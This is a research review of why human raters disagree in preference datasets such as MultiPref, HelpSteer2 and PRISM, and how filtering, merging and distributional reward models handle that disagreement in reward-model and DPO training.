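Zhang and colleagues looked for divided pairs, on which raters preferred different responses and at least one rater's preference was clear. MultiPref's raters had said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's raters had scored each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a clear one.

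By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure isn't strictly comparable with NVIDIA's 0.791, because it measures agreement on the gap between two scores, which includes the noise in both. But it is much closer to NVIDIA's 0.489 for raw comparisons than to any of the filtered values.

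A stricter definition of disagreement counts only pairs where each response had at least one rater clearly in its favour. This reverses the order of the two datasets, with 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The datasets use different scales, and four raters are more likely to include a dissenter than three, so these figures don't establish which group of raters was more divided.

The share of divided pairs, like an agreement rate, can't show whether raters had different tastes or made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues read the pairs to find out why raters disagreed.

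### Ten causes of disagreement

"Diverging Preferences" lists ten causes of disagreement, based on 100 response pairs from each dataset on which raters disagreed. Three of its authors then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. The frequency of each cause is below.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
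| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
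| Errors | False, broken or mistaken responses | 14% | 24% |

The percentages for each dataset add up to about 160 because one pair can have several causes of disagreement. For example, a long response with headings differs from a short one without them in both detail and format.

Many of the examples are ordinary requests. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either response, and raters could not determine which by being more careful.

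Disagreements over refusals are common in MultiPref and nearly absent from HelpSteer2, probably because the datasets use different prompts. MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of which invite a refusal. NVIDIA took most of HelpSteer2's prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and told raters to flag unsafe content.

Zhang and colleagues also measured their own agreement. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two researchers counted as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. By Krippendorff's convention, the MultiPref value is just high enough for tentative conclusions and the HelpSteer2 value is too low. The samples are also small, so a figure of 24% from 50 to 100 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 12 percentage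 points.

The study concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Its taxonomy supports a weaker claim, because it records only what could reasonably have divided raters, and almost any two responses differ in length or format. If 40% of the pairs on which raters agreed also differed noticeably in length, length would explain little of the disagreement.

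The taxonomy also has no category for raters' slips, such as misclicks. The text of the responses can't reveal a misclick, so a researcher reading the pair will probably attribute the disagreement to some difference in style. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which raters may overlook or weigh differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error, but the categories don't measure slips, so their true share could be higher or lower.

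Even so, random slips alone probably don't explain these labels. Many of the pairs have prompts that can reasonably be read in two ways, which gives raters an obvious reason to disagree. Taste and ambiguity seem to account for a substantial share of the divided pairs, though we can't safely put that share at 75%.

### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models' scores reflect this disagreement. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, one using the majority label for each pair and the other using every rater's label separately. They then compared the models' scores on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

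When trained on MultiPref's majority labels, the Bradley-Terry model gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning on agreed pairs, where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 66% on pairs that most raters called a tie. Training on all the labels lowered these averages to 67% and 58%. For HelpSteer2, the averages fell less, from 75% to 72% on agreed pairs and from 67% to 63% on ties.

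The researchers found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones, whichever labels they learned from. Ideally, the models would treat divided pairs more like ties than like agreed pairs. A different kind of reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict the merged helpfulness score directly, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs and 0.86 on ties. The gap was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on the sharply divided ones, where each response had a rater who clearly preferred it.

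It makes sense that majority labels would have this effect, since a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote become the same label. It is more surprising that training on all labels didn't help, since in theory an evenly split pair should end up with no gap between its scores. But the test pairs were new, and a reward model has to judge them from their text. Pairs that divide people often differ in something obvious, such as length. If longer responses win slightly more often overall, a big difference in length may produce a big gap in scores even when people are split. Training on all labels made the MultiPref model less confident in general, but not specifically about the pairs raters disagreed on.

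### Giving each response a range of scores

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish a pair of responses that everyone finds equally good from a pair that splits people evenly, because the two scores should be equal in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of possible scores for each response.

Their main version describes each response's score by a normal distribution. Subtracting one score from the other gives a distribution of differences, which the researchers divided into labels. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations of the scores until the predicted shares of these labels match the raters' shares.

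Two pairs of responses might both have an average difference of zero, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The model predicts that 68% of raters will call the first pair a tie and almost none will have a clear preference. For the second pair, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will clearly prefer one response and another 23% the other. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of zero.

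Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps to find divided pairs using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap in scores as the sign of a divided pair. For the new model, they compared the gap between the means with the standard deviations.

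Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. On MultiPref, the distributional model reached 0.615, which is 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2 it reached 0.582, and a variant that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, again about 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry model. The distributional and ordinary models both predicted which response people preferred 66% of the time on MultiPref.

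The gain is smaller than it looks. The two MultiPref baselines did worse than guessing, so reversing them to treat a *large* gap as the sign of a divided pair would have raised their scores to 0.54 and 0.56. An AUROC of 0.65 also means that the model ranks a divided pair below an agreed one about a third of the time, so a developer who used it to remove divided pairs would lose many agreed ones too.

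*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends this idea with a reward model that gives a probability to every score from 1 to 9. Unlike a normal distribution, the resulting distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp of raters. But the model's training data records only which response was chosen and which was rejected in each pair. Without several labels on the same pair, a wide distribution could mean that people would disagree or only that the model is unsure.

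### Model judges on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also ran a model judge on the same kinds of pairs, using a standard prompt that allowed ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73% of agreed pairs, 74% of divided pairs and 76% of sharply divided pairs, but in only 43% of pairs that most raters had called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner a little less often in divided pairs (57%) than in agreed pairs (65%) or sharply divided pairs (65%).

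Picking a winner isn't always a mistake, since a sensible judge may prefer the response that three out of four raters prefer. It matters more whether the judge consistently favors one kind of response, and on refusals it did. When raters were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it tended to choose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that flatly stated that the model could not comply.

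A benchmark that uses a model judge may mark down models whose developers adopt a consistent policy for contested requests, such as refusing if any user would want a refusal or asking what an unclear prompt means. The researchers used their distributional model to find the most divisive 5% of prompts in WildBench, a benchmark based on real requests. Among these 50 prompts, 21 set compliance against refusal, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify, and the judge preferred the other response in five. The sample is small and was selected for divisiveness, but both results suggest that the judge penalizes such policies. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of tests of general ability or scoring them separately.

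### For and against filtering

NVIDIA filtered its data because noisy labels can make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. The model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger helpful-harmless dataset. However, HelpSteer2 also had better responses and used graded scores, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

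*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted the pairs in the helpful-harmless dataset by how accurately and steadily a reward model learned them. Training on only the most robust pairs gave better results than training on all of them. Because the sorting used a model's behaviour rather than agreement between people, the discarded pairs may include some that are correctly labelled but hard to learn.

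Some labels are plainly wrong, and developers can correct them instead of deleting them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes checking existing labels against two reward models, keeping those that both models support and reversing others. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. When the filter was a single, weaker reward model, they agreed with only 57% of the reversals, which suggests that a bad filter can add nearly as many errors as it removes.

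Xu and colleagues object that filtering and merging treat every disagreement as an error. They want developers to reduce mistakes through better instructions and interfaces, but to keep differences that come from ambiguity or values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also questions merging, because it isn't clear what a merged label measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. For the necklace question, a majority for the long answer would reflect these raters' preference for detail more than the quality of the answer.

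NVIDIA's researchers say they allowed differences of up to two points partly because some disagreement is a matter of taste. But no threshold on the size of a disagreement can separate taste from error, because two people with firm and opposite tastes may be four points apart and a careless rater may be off by only one.

Removing raters has the same weakness. *Beyond Consensus* describes a long tradition of statistical methods that estimate each rater's reliability by assuming that every item has one true label. Under that assumption, a rater with unusual but consistent taste looks like one who makes many mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) applies such a method to MultiPref, giving less weight to raters it estimates to be unreliable instead of dropping them. A model trained this way with DPO won 44.4% of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, up from 39.3% with ordinary DPO. AlpacaEval 2 uses a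 model judge, so the gain could come from removing mistakes or from moving closer to the tastes the judge shares with most raters.

Filtering by agreement doesn't protect against bias that raters share, and it can make the bias worse. Suppose two of five raters notice the mistake in the long tap instructions and the other three don't. A rule that keeps the three closest labels may discard the two correct ones. The remaining labels agree perfectly, so the pair enters the training data as a reliable one.

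Random noise tends to cancel out over many labels, so it is a weaker reason to filter than defenders of filtering suggest. Filtering is most useful when a dataset is small, or when a developer has evidence besides disagreement that a label is wrong, such as a failed fact check or a rater who finished impossibly fast. If raters have read both responses and still disagree, a model trained without that pair will score the responses based on what it learned from other pairs, so dropping the pair doesn't make the model neutral between them.

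Developers can also keep the split between raters as the training target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) records the fraction of raters who preferred each response, so a MultiPref pair with three votes against one has a target of 0.75 instead of 1. This requires the release of individual labels, which developers can filter or merge later but cannot recover from an average. Xu and colleagues ask dataset makers to release these labels routinely, and note that NVIDIA has since added them to HelpSteer2.

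## Five ways to merge ratings, compared by the models they train

A project can train on every rater's label without merging the labels first. Training then merges them, because a reward model gives each response only one score. With two responses, the gap between their scores can match the raters' split exactly. With three or more, the scores may not be able to match every split at once, in which case they have to be a compromise.

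### What pooling computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this compromise is a ranking by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The result holds for a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to labels that depend on what the paper calls hidden context, which is anything the reward model has no information about, such as the rater's income or how she read the instructions.

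Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 55% of raters, so its average win rate is 55%. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. C averages 22.5%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to both of the others.

This happens because training adjusts each response's score until its predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual average. B's perfect record against C raises its score, and that same score is used to compare B with A. B's score ends up 0.53 above A's, so the model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, then a model trained to the optimum with β at 0.1 would write B about 200 times as often as A.

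B is a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. But B wins only because the data includes C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins by 55% to 45%. If A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of the responses being compared. Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If everyone who favours A pretends to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45% and A wins.

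The proof assumes unlimited labels and that every pair of responses is compared equally often. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda count picks the one the majority prefers. The result probably still matters in practice, because a reward model generalizes across prompts. If it learns from different prompts how short, medium and long answers compare, it is in effect ranking three kinds of answer.

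Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. The pooled scores then rank responses by how much raters value them on average. This formalizes the idea that random noise cancels out. Pooling can go wrong when the disagreement is concentrated on particular responses.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled labels therefore teach the chatbot to leave the grants out. This spares most users a small annoyance, but a poorer student may never learn how to pay for college. A preference label records which response a rater preferred but not how much the choice mattered. The researchers proved that no method can always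 recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many are collected.

Hidden context can come from the instructions too. For one part of Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other part the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts has no record of which rule applied. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The models preferred the harmful answer to a safe one about half the time when trained only on the helpfulness labels, rarely when trained only on the harmlessness labels, and about a quarter of the time when trained on both. Distributional reward models reduced this to 13–20% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores. These models were far weaker than today's, but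 mixing two criteria in one dataset can cause the same problem in a stronger model.

### DPO has the same property

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to DPO. With unlimited data, DPO most raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda count, measured against the mix of responses in the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of equal size prefer different responses, and a third response is neither group's favourite. Increasing that third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more labels from the same mix wouldn't help.

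DPO can also favour a response that nobody likes very much. In the paper's example, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first, even though its average score across the three groups is 1, compared with 1.33 for the long and short summaries.

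Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. They treated the four answers as competing responses. The answer that Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of each political group. A slight change in the mix of alternatives produced a different winner.

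They would rather maximize the average of the groups' scores, but they proved that nobody can learn even how that average ranks the options from anonymous labels. For example, suppose 67% of labels favour A over B. If every rater chooses A 67% of the time, A's average lead is 0.71. If half the raters choose A 97% of the time and the other half 37%, the labels look the same, but A's average lead is 1.47.

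Averaging also has a weakness, because a large lead for A in the Bradley-Terry model means that a rater chooses A very consistently, not necessarily that the rater cares a lot. A student who needs a Pell Grant and one who finds the subject slightly annoying may always make opposite choices, and their scores would then have equally large gaps in opposite directions.

### The same ratings merged in five ways

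Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared rules for merging ratings by training models on the merged ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five prompt-response pairs. The prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering. For some responses, the researchers had told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy.

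Participants used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, and stereotyped. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 items, averaging 3.1 raters per item. The researchers had removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspiciously uniform answers.

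Raters gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. This overstates how divided they were, because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. Three people choosing among five options at random would differ 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a more informative measure, was 0.33 for toxicity among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. All are well below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. The value for Black participants is the least certain, because the study had only 138 of them. If they received items at random, only about 100 items would have had two or more Black raters.

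Ali and colleagues merged the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score after training. It also shows what each rule does to an item that three people rated 2, 2 and 5, where 5 means "strongly agree" that the response is toxic.

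| Rule | Ratings of 2, 2 and 5 become | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 2 and 5 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | 2 or 5 | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | nothing (item dropped) | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that voting weakens training by suppressing minority views.

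### Is the disagreement a signal?

The result for averaging is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. An average of 3 could come from ratings of 2, 2 and 5 or from three people who all chose 3, so averaging removes the disagreement from the data just as voting does. Yet averaging reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating did, and the researchers describe the two as comparable.

A simpler explanation is that the better rules use more of the ratings. With five options and about three raters, votes often tie, either because two raters disagree or because three all give different ratings. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so their majority vote often amounted to picking one rater. This may be why those two rules had such similar results.

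Averaging everyone's ratings cancels some of the random noise. If one rating has a reliability of 0.38, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three a reliability of 0.65. Training on every rating probably has a similar effect, because DPO pools the ratings as it fits them. The finished model still has only one implicit score for each response, so it doesn't preserve the disagreement in the data.

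The comparison is also hard to interpret because the rules produce training sets of different sizes. Keeping every rating leaves about three times as many labels as averaging, and full consensus leaves only about 15% of the items. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings when comparing demographic groups but don't describe doing so for the merging rules. They also don't report how many examples each rule produced, so the label counts in the table are calculated from the numbers of items and ratings. They could have tested whether consensus itself did any harm by also training on 260 items chosen at random.

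The way the preference pairs were built may also favour averaging. The paper's supplement defines the chosen response in each pair as the one with the higher rating on the quality in question. Each participant rated only five randomly drawn items, so hardly anyone would have rated two responses to the same prompt, and most pairs probably compare ratings from different people. If a strict rater gives one response a 4 for toxicity and a lenient rater gives another a 2, the difference may come from the raters rather than the responses. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this problem.

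Some of the reduction in toxicity may have little to do with the toxicity ratings. Training only on ratings for emotional awareness reduced toxicity by about 0.146, the same as training on one random rater's toxicity ratings. All the trained models started without normal safety training, so training on almost any preference for considerate answers may have made them less toxic.

Low toxicity is also only one of several goals, and a model could achieve it by giving bland answers. The researchers scored the trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness but not on helpfulness. Training on ratings of both qualities together reduced toxicity by 0.159, while training on toxicity ratings alone reduced it by 0.243. Emotional awareness improved no more with the combined ratings than with either set alone. As in the helpful-harmless data, mixing two criteria in one dataset weakened the results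 on one of them.

GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, which is good enough for a rough comparison. But to learn whether the trained models serve people whose views a majority vote would discard, the researchers would have to ask those people rather than rely on one model's scores.

The experiment supports averaging graded ratings instead of taking a vote, since both rules produce one label per item and averaging did clearly better. It doesn't show that disagreement between raters is itself useful for training.

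### Rating scales and demographic groups

Ali and colleagues also converted the toxicity ratings to coarser scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, by 0.225 with three (disagree, neutral and agree) and by 0.198 with two. Coarser scales discard information. Responses rated "disagree" and "strongly disagree" can form a preference pair on the five-point scale but are tied on the others. The two-point version also dropped every neutral rating. The participants all used the five-point scale, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated with fewer options. It also doesn't test pairwise choices, where raters compare two responses directly.

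Some demographic groups rated the same responses differently. The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82). If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% greater for Black participants than for White participants, and 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals. Participants aged 51 to 60 found the responses less helpful than those under 31 did. Americans and Germans showed no clear difference on any of the five qualities. Of the 70 comparisons of this kind in the analysis, seven had p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance would produce about one, so most of these seven differences are probably real.

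The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. For toxicity, the choice of raters mattered less than the choice between averaging and voting, which changed the score by 0.071.

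If one group rates every response a point higher than another group does, the ranking stays the same and DPO gets the same pairs, so a group's generosity doesn't explain these results. The models can differ only if the groups rank the responses differently or if one group's ratings are noisier.

The results also don't show that White or liberal raters are better at teaching emotional awareness, because GPT-4o-mini scored the models by its own standard. Black participants may value forms of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini misses, so a model trained on their ratings could score lower while suiting them better.

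### When several responses are acceptable

All five rules assume that each response has one correct rating. Choosing a single best response similarly assumes that each prompt has one, and *Hidden Consensus* tests this assumption with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked three model-written responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses each had majority approval, so choosing one winner would discard another that most raters found acceptable. On 41%, at least two responses tied for the most support.

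The 79% is less surprising than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they rated, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a response that gave practical advice. Two of them also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options.

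The study trained no models. A reward model wouldn't necessarily discard the second response, since it should give two responses about equal scores if raters like them equally. The second response may disappear later, when optimization with a small β concentrates on whichever response scores slightly higher.

The study's objection to forced choices seems stronger. A rater who has to choose between two good responses produces the same label as one who finds the losing response unacceptable. If raters could mark both responses as acceptable, developers would know which pairs need a winner.

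### Alternatives to one pooled reward

*Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on models that serve people with different values and distinguishes three aims. An Overton model presents several reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model adopts a particular view on request. A distributional model gives each view about as often as a chosen population holds it.

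Developers can train a separate reward model for each group of raters, but they need personal information about raters and a way to decide which group a user belongs to. Small groups also provide little data. The 138 Black participants in Ali and colleagues' study supplied only 690 toxicity ratings. Members of the same group also often disagree (alpha is 0.33 to 0.44 within groups), so a group's reward model would still misrepresent many of its members.

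Another proposal, known as max-min, is to maximize the score of whichever group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues object that preference labels can't identify the worst-off group, because only the differences between a group's scores affect its choices. Suppose one group scores response A at 2 and B at 1, while another scores A at 0 and B at 3. Max-min picks B, whose lowest score is 1. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its choices, but now max-min picks A, whose lowest score is 2. An average doesn't have this problem, because adding 10 to one group's scores raises every response's average by the same amount.

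Developers need to know something about who gave each label to learn that average. Shirali and colleagues found that even a second label from the same rater helps. They use it to estimate how much raters differ and to correct DPO approximately. If every group labels every pair, developers can learn the average exactly from the pairs on which all groups agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of unanimous votes for A to unanimous votes for B is e raised to the sum of the groups' score gaps. This method uses consensus better than the rule that did badly in the toxicity experiment, but it requires a rater from every group and still discards most of the data when groups often disagree. The researchers proved that no DPO-style method can use the other pairs and still be sure of finding the right answer. Training individual reward models avoids discarding data but takes more computing and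 storage.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* learns several reward functions at once and needs no information about who the raters are. The functions are chosen so that if 70% of raters prefer one response to another, about 70% of the functions score it higher. Each function leads to a different trained model, so developers have to train several models and decide which one answers a given user.

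Steerable methods leave that decision to the user or the developer. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a few scored examples to match a model's choices to a chosen profile of values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a dataset that steers models towards a particular country's values, and people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting responses more representative of their national values. The toxicity experiment lacked this kind of test. However, a model that suits a country on the whole may still suit many of its people badly.

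None of these methods can learn much from raters who are given very similar responses to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models. The usual ways of collecting preference labels offer raters responses so similar that the labels can't reveal this variety, even along two of the main dimensions on which values differ around the world. The paper recommends deliberately generating candidate responses that differ.

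## PRISM and PluriHarms: raters who contradict themselves

Keeping every rater's label, or training a separate reward model for each group, makes sense only if the labels reflect raters' actual tastes. If a rater would choose response A today and response B next week, her label reveals little about her values. Researchers can't check for this in most preference datasets, because no rater judges the same item twice.

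### Asking one rater twice

Agreement between raters sets only a lower limit on how consistent each rater is. Suppose a rater chooses A with probability q each time she sees a certain pair. She gives the same answer on two independent occasions with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaged over a pool of raters, this becomes

average self-agreement = agreement between raters + 2 × variance of q across raters

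On average, raters agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, because the variance between raters' preferences can't be negative. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. They might have agreed with themselves only 73% of the time, if they were all equally likely to choose a given response, or 100% of the time, if each rater always made the same choice. A retest would have distinguished these cases.

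Raters' agreement with each other and their agreement with themselves can differ widely. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between raters was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. When raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Two random scores would be that close 52% of the time, but raters who were guessing would be unlikely to come that close on every repeat.

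In a retest, a rater who remembers her first answer will look more consistent than she is. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that the extra work can also make raters careless or lead them to lower their standards when tired. It proposes checking consistency without repeats, by testing whether a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A changed answer may also be an improvement. One practitioner told Harvey and colleagues that people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they work.

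### Answers without opinions

Political scientists met this problem in opinion surveys. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they seemed almost random. Answers given four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers given two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have been weaker over four years.

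Converse's explanation was that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. If 40% of people never change their answer to a yes-or-no question and 60% toss a coin each time, the correlation between two rounds of answers is about 0.4, however far apart the rounds are. He later called the random answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other researchers have objected that a vague question can produce unstable answers even from people with firm views.

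The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different kind of instability in his 1995 article "The Construction of Preference". People often have no ranking of their options until someone asks for one, so they build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that Slovic published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people often chose the gamble with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. People are also more likely to choose a treatment when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing.

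These two kinds of instability should affect training differently. Non-attitudes pull the vote on a pair towards 50–50, which shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores but doesn't favour either one. Constructed preferences can consistently favour one response if many raters notice the same feature, such as an alarming word.

### Searching for near-repeats

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of instability in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show raters the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness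 of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Neither dataset repeats prompts by design, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-duplicate prompts. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they describe as about one standard deviation of a rater's score changes.

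| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM median can be far from the pooled rate of 19.9% if some raters have many more pairs than others. Suppose one rater has 90 pairs and is inconsistent on 10, while two others have five pairs each and are inconsistent on three each. The pooled rate is 16%, but the median rater's rate is 60%.

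This doesn't seem to be what happened in PRISM. The appendix mentions an earlier estimate that 26.55% of PRISM raters had at least one inconsistent pair, which would mean the median rater had none. The median of 56.4% fits a separate robustness check much better, which found 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same threshold of 0.9, 54.9% of them inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the second pool is 64 times larger. PRISM's raters saw up to four responses to each opening prompt, so the larger pool may consist mostly of different responses to the same prompt. A rater who scores a good answer and a bad answer 15 points apart is doing what the task requires. The 56.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself on more than half of similar items.

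Even the 19.9% includes some legitimate differences. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical prompts and responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model.

### The exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases by asking whether a stable preference was plausible, how good the response was, and whether reasonable standards could conflict. The scores within each case differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average.

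| Class | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement with a user's statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

It's hard to imagine what opinion could produce all three scores for the greeting. The scores for the neutral answer about Kanye West are easier to understand, because a rater could see it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

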